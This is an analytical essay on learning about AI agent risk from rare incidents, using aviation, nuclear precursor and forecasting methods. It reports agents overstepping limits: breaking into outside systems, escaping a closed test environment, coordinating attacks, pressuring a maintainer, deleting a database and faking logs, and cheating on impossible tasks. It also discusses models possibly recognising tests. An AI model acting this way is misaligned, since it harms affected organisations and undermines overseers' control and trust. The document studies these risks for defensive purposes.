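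When they held back from attacking, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% on AISI's test may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity more than restraint. The newer Claude models gave better reasons, but a model that suspected it was in an alignment test might well give the same ones.

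The attack rate on AISI's test fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. For awareness alone to explain this, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs, assuming it was as willing to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect an alignment test. Training therefore probably contributed something, but it is hard to tell how much, because slightly less awareness could still explain most of the fall.

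Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test will probably become less informative. AISI reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A more direct approach would be to vary how strongly a model suspects a test, keep the scenario the same and see whether the model's behavior changes. Until someone does this for Mythos 5.2, a company deciding how much access to give the model should treat 3.1% as the rate for a model that may have known it was being watched.

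## Which lessons carry over to a different system

A company that runs its own agent on its own network can't adopt the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2, or any other rate from 2026. It may still be able to learn from the incidents, because their logs contain much more than counts, and some of that detail may hold for other agents and networks.

### How to learn from a single event

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations learn from events that rarely happen to them. They reviewed two strategies. An organisation can study a single event in much greater detail, or it can simulate experience, for example by imagining how a near miss might have ended. The second strategy presumably explains the "or fewer" in the title, since it lets an organisation learn about a disaster it has never had.

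The details of Anthropic's January incident add information that a tally of intrusions would leave out. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the model, an early version of Opus 4.6, tried to abort the task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration. It then tried to give up seven more times. An analyst can imagine a variant in which the command worked and the run ended there. Any company can check whether its own agents have a working way to stop, without knowing how often agents try to.

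Airlines have long learned from near misses. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and gives pilots who report a possible violation limited protection from penalties. After a crash, the system's analysts search the reports for near accidents in similar conditions. They noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. A few such reports are enough to show that the distance isn't always safe. But the reports didn't reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which acted only after several accidents.

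The same system shows the limits of the method. Tamuz warns that the number of voluntary reports is an unreliable guide to changes in safety, and the same is true of the AI databases. She also writes that after a single accident, investigators may struggle to tell a precursor from a coincidence. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), an article about a study led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, reports that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Crash investigators will therefore usually find that the crew made an error, whether or not it contributed to the crash. Madsen's study nevertheless found that US airlines ignore too many near misses, although they learn well from accidents.

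March and colleagues cautioned that their proposed methods are not guaranteed to produce valid knowledge, better performance or even agreement about what happened. They also saw a tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. A company needs some agreement before it can act, but a team can agree on the wrong interpretation, and there are more to choose from when the log is detailed.

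### What one event can rule out

*Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on how organisations learn from rare events, distinguishes between treating such an event as a probability, usually calculated from how often it occurs, and treating it as an occasion to make sense of its particular features. A single AI incident is mainly useful in the second way.

OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access, which refuted any assumption a developer might have made before July 2026 that agents couldn't do so. One case was enough, whether or not it was representative, because a counterexample counts however it was found. Gaps in the incident record therefore weaken existence proofs less than they weaken most other lessons.

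One event can also refute a very low estimate, if the analyst knows how many runs there were. Suppose a company believes that fewer than one run in a million will end in a break-in, and then has a break-in within its first 1,000 runs. If the company were right, the chance of that would be at most 0.1%, so its estimate was almost certainly too low. But one event is too little to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end.

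However, the escape only shows that escape was possible for that system. The developer's next model may lack the skill or the tendency that led to it. To apply the lesson to that model, analysts need to explain what made the escape possible and whether those conditions still exist.

### Trying and getting through

Bouke gives a simple mathematical version of such an account. An agent makes up to K attempts at a task. A run can end when the agent completes the task as authorised, stops safely by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person, or escapes by taking an action that has an effect outside the approved limits. A monitor can also end the run. Otherwise the agent continues, even after the environment blocks an attempt to overstep those limits.

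The chance of an escape at any one attempt, given that the run is still going, is

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the chance that the environment lets that action take effect. In AISI's incident, the agent tried something outside its limits, but the environment blocked it because the maintainer refused the malicious code.

To get the total risk, Bouke adds up the chance of an escape at each attempt, multiplied by the chance that the run has lasted that long. If h is the chance that a run ends at a given attempt in any of these ways, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

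F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + …

with one term for each attempt. If the chances stay the same throughout, this becomes

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

When a run has no other way to finish, h equals e, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − ab)ᴷ.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of trying to overstep at each attempt:

| Share of tries that get through | Chance of a safe stop at each attempt | Risk over 20 attempts | Risk over 100 attempts |
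| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 20% |

The agent's tendency to try is the same in every row, but the total risk ranges from 1% to 92%. A company that applied the 40% figure to a well-sealed network would overestimate its risk fortyfold, and one that applied the 1% figure to a leaky network would underestimate it by the same factor. The mechanism carries over better because the company can use its own values for the environment and the number of attempts.

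A risk estimate can carry over to a different system only if somebody has measured separately how often the agent tries a harmful action and how often the environment lets a try through. A 40% risk over 20 opportunities could come from an agent that tries 5% of the time in an environment that lets half of its tries through, or from one that tries half of the time in an environment that lets 5% through. In an environment that lets 1% through, the risk over 20 opportunities would be about 1% for the first agent and about 10% for the second.

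Bouke found just two evaluations that reported both attempts and successes from the same runs. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). Someone who saw only the successes would think the first model was far more inclined to overstep, although it tried slightly less often.

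The last row of the table shows how much a working exit can matter, especially on long tasks. Some experimental support comes from ImpossibleBench, a test cited by Bouke in which the instructions and the scoring contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) cheated in 54% of cases on one version, but in only 9% when it could flag the task for a human. The option may have worked by giving the model a way to stop or by making it less inclined to cheat, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

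### The two factors affect each other

Bouke warns that a and b are "not a causal separation" between a property of the agent and a property of the environment. What an agent tries depends on its tools and on what the environment has already blocked. How often its attempts succeed depends on which ones it chooses.

This limits how freely an analyst can change one factor while holding the other fixed. Suppose a company seals its network so that 1% of tries get through instead of 50%, and expects the risk over 20 attempts to fall from 40% to 1%. If blocked agents respond by trying three times as often, the risk will be about 3%, which is still a large improvement but three times what the company expected.

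A more capable agent also changes b, even if the environment stays the same. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and a weaker model probably wouldn't have found it. An environment that blocked 99% of an old agent's attempts may block far fewer of a new one's, so a company can't treat b as a fixed property of its network.

Running many agents raises a related problem. If ten agents each have a 1% risk of escaping and act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.6%. Bouke points out that agents may not be independent when they share a model or an environment, in which case the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. These bounds assume that each agent's own risk stays at 1%, which may not be true if the agents share what they find.

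### What 22 incidents and 102 evaluations recorded

Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations of agents, dated from January 2025 to September 2026, to see whether published evidence was enough to estimate these quantities. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an effect outside the approved limits. The other two were experiments whose effects had to stay inside a sandbox.

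The 20 out of 22 figure is a poor guide to b and doesn't show that most environments are too permissive, because incidents usually come to light when something gets through. If environments blocked 99% of tries, a list of the remaining 1% would look much the same. Bouke accepts that we can't estimate b from the incident reports, because they give neither the number of blocked tries nor the number of tries before the successful one.

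The reports give more detail on what agents were doing when they overstepped. In six incidents, the agent couldn't complete its task within its limits, and in nine others the report doesn't make clear whether it could. According to the reports, the agent carried on in 13 incidents instead of stopping or asking for help. Google's Gemini, by contrast, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real.

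One calculation in the audit compares troublesome tasks with ordinary ones, which most incident reports don't allow. OpenAI had published that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The ratio of the two rates of discussion is

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

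so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had. This is good evidence that apparently impossible tasks encourage agents to overstep, and it agrees with what AISI suspected about its own tests. The ratio for each attempt could be much lower, though, since agents probably spent longer on the unsolved tasks and had more chances to post. A company could reasonably carry over the lesson that impossible tasks are risky, but not the 47.

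The evaluations had different gaps:

| What the evaluation did | Number out of 102 |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded an effect outside the limits or a violation of the task's rules | 87 |
| Treated a safe stop as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Did both of these | 20 |
| Distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Released step-by-step logs, at least partly | 26 |

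No evaluation recorded everything needed to estimate the full model. Seventy-nine evaluations counted an agent that ran out of attempts as having failed, which hides how many runs might have ended in an escape with more attempts. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. A 5% chance per minute and a 5% chance per tool call may describe very different agents.

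Bouke designed both the model and the audit, so the audit's questions naturally cover what the model needs. Some of the classifications were also uncertain. When a second reader checked whether each incident's task had been possible, the two readings agreed in only 55% of cases, with a kappa of 0.33. Most disagreements were about whether to infer an answer or record it as unknown. The main finding about the evaluations is more robust, because no evaluation had a complete record even when every unclear answer was read as generously as possible.

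### Deciding whether a past incident applies

When a company starts planning a product, someone usually has to judge which past incidents are relevant. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that helps with this. It draws on 2,034 incidents from a public collection and 10,443 AI products from the website Product Hunt. For each product, it ranks the incidents and presents five, with generated scenarios of how something similar might happen and suggestions for preventing it.

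The original ranking compared products and incidents on the wording of their descriptions and on eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the scale of operation. Tang and colleagues set the weights using 50,000 product-incident pairs that OpenAI's older model GPT-4o had rated for relevance. They then compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a simpler program that matched only the text. GPT-4o rated RiskLens's recommendation as more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%).

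For example, the text-matching program paired a digital wallet with a dispute over the images used to train an art generator. RiskLens matched the wallet with an incident in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations and account details. A chatbot and a wallet are different products, but both hold information that strangers shouldn't see.

GPT-4o supplied both the training ratings and the verdicts, so the 86.2% partly measures how well the system learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. Tang and colleagues compared 50 of the verdicts with a human's and found 86% agreement, but the human was one of the three researchers. The system also won 85.3% of comparisons on products from the following 20 months. That is reassuring because the products had changed a good deal. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the collection but 18% of the additions. However, this test still measured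 relevance as rated by GPT-4o, and nobody checked whether the products went on to have the kinds of incident that RiskLens had recommended.

Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people use the system, mostly to learn what they considered when deciding whether an incident applied. All were graduate students or researchers with some experience of AI. Each drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored the recommended incidents and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and confidence. The study had no control group or independent assessment of the plans, so the higher ratings might have come from spending another hour on the task.

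The participants' comments are more useful than their ratings. They wanted to know who could be hurt, which country's laws applied, what data the product handled and which safeguards it already had. One pointed out that an incident involving the use of personal data without permission might not apply to a company that already had informed consent. In Bouke's terms, the participants were looking for differences that would change a or b.

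Tang and colleagues turned these comments into 13 more features and retrained the system, which then won 91.4% of comparisons with the text-matching program. They also rewrote the judging criteria to reflect the participants' concerns, so the rise from 86.2% doesn't show how much the new features helped. In the retrained system, the setting in which a company deploys the product had the largest weight of the 21 features. The mechanism of failure ranked tenth and existing safeguards ranked 14th. Those weights reflect GPT-4o's judgments of relevance, and a mechanism could matter much more to whether a failure recurs. Tang and colleagues also note that recording that a safeguard exists doesn't show whether it would stop the failure.

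### Sorting incidents by how the harm came about

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the mechanism first. Hoffmann drew on a detailed review of more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database and identified six ways in which harm comes about:

| Mechanism | How the harm happens |
| --- | --- |
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to cause harm |
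| Misuse | A user turns it to harm against the developer's intentions |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results |
| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system don't correct it |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage where it is used |

Sorting incidents by mechanism can connect cases that have little else in common. In one of Hoffmann's examples, a testing organisation used voice recognition to catch people who took English tests on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have warned staff that something was wrong. They still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. The software was nothing like an AI agent, but staff who review an AI monitor's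 alerts could also trust them despite an implausibly high flag rate.

The categories also show where a safeguard won't help. Chicago's police used a system to detect gunfire by sound, which led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help. A more accurate detector might not have solved this, because the delay came from the time officers spent responding to the system's alerts. A threat model that listed only malfunctions and attacks would have left out this problem.

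To check the categories, Hoffmann applied them to a random sample of 200 database entries. AI failures played a part in 89. Another 48 could have been misuse or harm by design, because it was unclear from the reports whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one for harm. A company needs to know which, since it can restrict its own model but can't control a system that somebody else built to cause harm.

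The 89 in 200 can't serve as a base rate because the database is biased towards newsworthy events and so, as Hoffmann notes, may under-represent integration harms. It also can't easily capture harms that build up gradually, such as the effect of relying on AI in education. And the categories are broad. Facial recognition errors that led to wrongful arrests count as AI failures, and an agent that breaks into another company's system probably would too, though the two need different safeguards.

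Hoffmann suggests the six mechanisms as a starting point for the risk modelling that the European code of practice calls for. They would work well as a checklist to avoid overlooking a whole type of harm, but they include no probabilities and few of the conditions that make a harm more likely. Hoffmann also concluded that the risk of harm had so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, because many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. A list of incidents can't establish that without a count of how many systems of each kind were in use. All six of the serious incidents of 2026 involved advanced general-purpose models that overstepped their limits during a task, and none of the six mechanisms is specific to that behaviour.

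## How to check a threat model before the next incident

A company can draw lessons carefully from other organizations' incidents and still have a threat model that misses its own incidents. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open problems in AI risk modelling. Analysts can still test a threat model without waiting for a disaster. Most of the tests involve building the model from part of the evidence and checking whether it fits the rest.

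### Leaving incidents out

The easiest check, leave-one-out, uses only the incidents already on record. Analysts set one incident aside, rebuild the threat model from the others, and see whether it covers the one they set aside. They repeat this for each incident and report the share covered.

Each time the analysts leave out an incident, they have to rebuild the whole model from the others, including the choice of conditions. In the earlier example with four incidents and 50 meaningless features, a list of every feature on which all four match will fit each of them, because the analysts used all four to write it. If they write a new list from the other three each time, it will fit the incident they left out only about 0.1% of the time.

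Analysts also have to leave out incidents with a shared cause together. Anthropic's four intrusions all took place in one partner's test environments, possibly because of a single misunderstanding. With three of them still in the model, the fourth is hardly a new case. Suppose the analysts apply the check to the six serious incidents of 2026, using a strict threat model that includes everything the remaining incidents have in common:

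| Left out | One thing the remaining incidents share | Does the model cover the missing incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of Anthropic's four | A cybersecurity test with safeguards off | Yes |
| OpenAI's | An internet connection that was already open | No, the models broke out of a closed environment |
| AISI's | Nobody meant the agents to reach the internet | No, AISI gave them access |
| All four of Anthropic's | Agents tried to hide what they had done | No, Anthropic found no such attempt |

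The model covers four of the six incidents when each is left out in turn, but none of the three organisations when the same test is done by organisation. The second result is a better guide to what would happen at a fourth organisation, although three cases are very few.

The analysts could respond by dropping the conditions that failed and keeping only "a cybersecurity test with safeguards off". That version covers all six incidents whichever ones they leave out. But leave-one-out can't show whether the condition matters, because every incident on record meets it. Laboratories may have found these incidents in cybersecurity tests mainly because that is where they looked, and the check wouldn't reveal this. Vague models also pass the check more easily, so the analysts should run the model on ordinary jobs too and count how many it flags.

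### Freezing the model at a date

In a rolling backtest, analysts limit the threat model to what was public by a past date and score it on the incidents that came next. Then they move the date forward, update the model and repeat. They end up with a series of scores and a list of incidents that no scenario covered.

For agent incidents, a natural cutoff would be June 30, 2026, just before the Hugging Face intrusion. The analysts could use older cases, such as the coding agent that deleted a database and created false logs, and anything the companies had published about their models by then. They would write down scenarios and the probability that each would come to light by the end of September. A threat model built this way would probably have included agents that ignore their limits and cover it up. It would probably have missed agents asking one another for help with an attack, since Slocum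 and colleagues found that safety researchers hadn't singled out most of the behaviours in the Hugging Face incident as especially worrying.

The next freeze could be September 30. The summer's break-ins were public by then, and an analyst might well have specified the one condition that survived leave-one-out, a cybersecurity test with safeguards off. That condition would have failed within weeks, because in October Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unapproved actions on real websites during other kinds of work, including the invented eyewitness account sent to the Philadelphia police. These cases were much less serious than the break-ins, so the analyst would have to decide beforehand whether such cases count.

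Anyone running the backtest would also have to sort incidents by when they were discovered. Anthropic's earliest intrusion happened in January, but nobody found it until August, so a threat model frozen in June can't include it. The backtest therefore scores forecasts of what will be discovered, which depends on how hard companies search as well as on what agents do.

Hindsight can leak into a backtest in several ways. Someone who followed the news in July can easily write a scenario about agents sharing a message board and believe they would have thought of it in June. Even if a colleague who missed the news writes the scenarios, asking them about message boards would reveal the answer. Anthropic also revised its explanation of its incidents between July and September, so the analysts need copies of each page as it stood on the freeze date. If they use a language model to write the scenarios,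 its training data must end before that date.

It is safest to check a threat model that somebody actually published at the time. Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 qualifies, but no later event can prove or disprove its main conclusion, that the risk was "very low".

### Publishing probabilities in advance

Forecasters can avoid most of these leaks by publishing numerical probabilities before the events and scoring them afterwards, but they need to define the events precisely. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A forecast of "a serious AI incident by 2028" is similarly ambiguous. Most people would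 count the Hugging Face intrusion as serious, yet it fell below California's reporting threshold.

Even a perfectly worded forecast of a rare event takes a very long time to check. Suppose the true risk of an AI disaster is 2% a year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. To compare them, we can multiply together the probabilities each gave to what happened every year, then divide the first forecaster's product by the second's. The result is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 20 would be fairly strong evidence for the first forecaster.

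A year with a disaster doubles the ratio. A year without one lowers it by about 1%, because the first forecaster gave that outcome 98% and the second gave it 99%. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per year is

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

A ratio of 20 corresponds to ln(20), or about 3 nats (units of evidence measured with natural logarithms). The better forecaster needs about 765 years on average to reach it, during which there would be about 15 disasters. The fastest possible route is five disasters in five years. There is a 36% chance that no disaster happens in the first 50 years, and the record would then slightly favour the forecaster who was wrong.

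US presidential elections are much easier to forecast than AI disasters, but they pose a similar problem. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a better forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of the better record. Their estimates are too short because they assumed that forecasters' skill never changes and that elections are independent.

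| Better forecaster | Rival | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the winner 75% of the time | Tosses a coin | 96 years |
| Picks the winner 55% of the time | Tosses a coin | 2,236 years |
| Gives the favourite 89%, which is exactly right | Always says 50% | 28 years |
| Gives the favourite 89%, which is exactly right | Always says 85% | 2,588 years |

So a few decades can be enough to expose a forecaster who knows nothing, but separating two reasonable ones can take millennia.

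Each election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, which would seem to provide far more data. But if the polls are wrong in one state, they are often wrong in others. Grimmer and colleagues show how much this matters with a simplified formula. If a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and any two results within an election have a correlation of ρ in whether the forecaster got them right, then

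variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single result. Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, and only more elections reduce that one.

By the same formula, agents in one incident shouldn't count as separate cases. If 700 agents take part in an intrusion and their behaviour has a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent agents. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 43 test runs provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

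Forecasters get results much sooner if they predict smaller events. Suppose near misses occur independently at an average of 20 a year, and one forecaster predicts that rate while another predicts ten. The likelihood ratio in favor of the first forecast would reach 20 in about nine months. AI developers replace their models so often that forecasts of smaller events may be the only kind they can score while the system is still in use. But a good record of predicting near misses doesn't show how often one turns into a disaster.

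### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on that problem since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The programme released NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June. Reactor cores are rarely damaged, but generators fail and power lines go down every year. The programme estimates how close each of these lesser events came to damaging a core.

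Nuclear accident precursor assessment starts with reports that power plants must file by law. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and would readily notice a missing report, so compliance is "virtually absolute" (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). A contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts take a computer model of the plant and mark whatever broke during the event as broken. They leave everything else at its normal chance of failing unless the event calls for a change. The model then gives the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. If the event was only a broken part, with no shutdown or other emergency, analysts calculate how much the broken part raised the probability of core damage while it was out of action.

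The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at one in a million. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Of these, 24 went to analysts and nine turned out to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported.

To estimate how often accidents happen, researchers add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the years of operation:

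core damage rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ reactor-years

If ten events over 100 reactor-years each had a one in 1,000 probability of leading to core damage, the estimated rate of core damage would be one in 10,000 per reactor-year, even if no core was damaged.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) compare estimating accident rates from precursors with counting accidents in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. Worldwide, there had been five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. For US reactors since 1980, they used 327 precursors to estimate a rate of 0.6 per 10,000, with an 80% interval from 0.4 to 0.8. The precursor estimate is clearly much more precise on paper, although the two rates cover different reactors and periods, and their intervals use different levels of confidence.

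### A storm in Iowa, and whose numbers these are

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators kept its safety equipment running. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water system, so operators opened a bypass. Outside power returned after about 25 hours, and the core was never damaged.

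NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. In the most likely route to an accident, both generators would have failed, then both high-pressure systems that pump water into the reactor, and nobody would have restored power within half an hour.

The estimate depends heavily on portable pumps and generators that the plant kept for emergencies and didn't need that day. If the analysts had left this equipment out, the probability would have been 78 in 10,000, almost ten times as high. Yet they had no settled data on how reliable it was. They assumed it fails three times as often as permanent equipment, and used placeholder values for the chance that operators would make a mistake with it.

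The main objection to using precursors as a check is that their seriousness is calculated with the model being checked. The storm really happened, but the 8 in 10,000 came from that model. If the model underestimates how often two generators fail together, it will underestimate both the accident rate and the seriousness of every precursor involving generators. The interval of 0.4 to 0.8 doesn't account for this. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the model-based analysis is complete, and report that NRC's models missed 30% of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Sattison records that in 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information.

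A few events can also dominate the total. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two account for about 65% of the combined risk, and the Iowa storm is one of them. Removing the credit for portable equipment from the analysis of that storm alone would more than triple the decade's total.

Still, analysts can use the events to test parts of the model that don't depend on its final number. They could compare how often storms cut off power with how often the model predicted it. They also learned that the standard model of the plant left out the option of bypassing a clogged strainer, which operators had just done, so the analysts added it. Precursors are therefore more useful for finding what a model leaves out than for confirming its accident rate.

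### What an AI version would need

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of AI incidents is at an early stage, whereas other safety-critical industries already forecast their own incidents. It cites Mylius, who used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees, which are diagrams that show which combinations of failures lead to a harm. An AI precursor programme would also need the probability of each failure.

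In AISI's incident, the maintainer refused the agent's malicious code. Suppose maintainers would accept such code 20% of the time, users would install it before anyone noticed the problem in 30% of those cases, and it would do serious damage in 10% of the cases where they did. The chance that a malicious submission causes serious damage would then be 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the first by sending harmless but flawed code to maintainers who had agreed to take part. Developers could also plant misconduct in their own logs and count how often a monitor catches it, much as nuclear plants regularly test their backup generators.

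The programme would also need to choose a harm as its equivalent of core damage. "Catastrophe" is too vague, but an agent controlling another organisation's systems for more than a day might work. It would then need reports of lesser events from every developer, inspectors who could find unreported ones, and a count of the hours agents had worked. Pooling the reports would help only if the companies recorded events in the same way and kept doing so. Sattison warns against reading overall trends into the nuclear reports because the selection criteria and models changed so often.

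Some differences from reactors would remain. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes people can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor fit for language models working in open-ended environments. Unlike a generator, which doesn't react to the other safety equipment, an agent can put pressure on a maintainer, as AISI's did, so the 20% could rise with each attempt. And many reactors of similar design have run for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before collecting enough precursors to learn much about it. The estimates would probably be most useful for ranking events, so that investigators spend their time on the near misses with the fewest remaining barriers.

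### Decisions that rely less on the model

NRC's own model showed a high risk from the storm, but NRC credited the plant's safety margins and defence in depth with limiting the danger. Defence in depth means having several barriers, so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. A company with an unproven threat model can likewise favour safeguards that help even if the model is wrong.

Suppose the invented company with the password problem faces a 5% chance each year of a breach costing $20 million, for an expected loss of $1 million. An alarm for unauthorised passwords costs $50,000 a year and stops 90% of breaches that involve passwords, but no others. Giving each agent access only to the files for its current job costs $300,000 a year, mostly in slower work, and stops 80% of breaches of any kind. If the two safeguards work independently, the total yearly costs, including expected losses,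 are:

| Safeguard | If breaches involve passwords | If breaches happen some other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Password alarm | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Limited access | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $370,000 | $550,000 |

The alarm alone is the best choice only if the company is at least 69% sure that passwords are the problem. Below 28%, limited access alone is best, and in between, the company should pay for both. Three incidents from a password alarm are a poor basis for being 69% sure. But if its threat model is right, a company that pays for limited access spends $350,000 a year more than it needs to. The 80% is also an estimate, and OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

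Human approval can stop mistakes that nobody predicted, but it takes more staff time the more often it is required. If an employee spent two minutes approving each of the company's 300,000 yearly jobs, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five full-time staff. They might soon approve everything without looking. Requiring approval only when an agent contacts an outside system would take much less time, but it would miss an agent misusing files inside the company.

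Safety margins also block safe systems. Suppose the company won't release an agent until it has completed 300 test runs without overstepping, which by the rule of three keeps the plausible rate of overstepping below 1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would fail this test 59% of the time. The company could instead release the agent with narrow permissions and widen them as it completes more runs without overstepping. This limits the damage if the agent is unsafe, but it takes longer to get the full benefit of a safe agent.

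Companies notice these drawbacks every day, while the benefits are mostly incidents that never happen. When Anthropic chose between its two versions of Mythos 5, it gave up the boundary training for usability.
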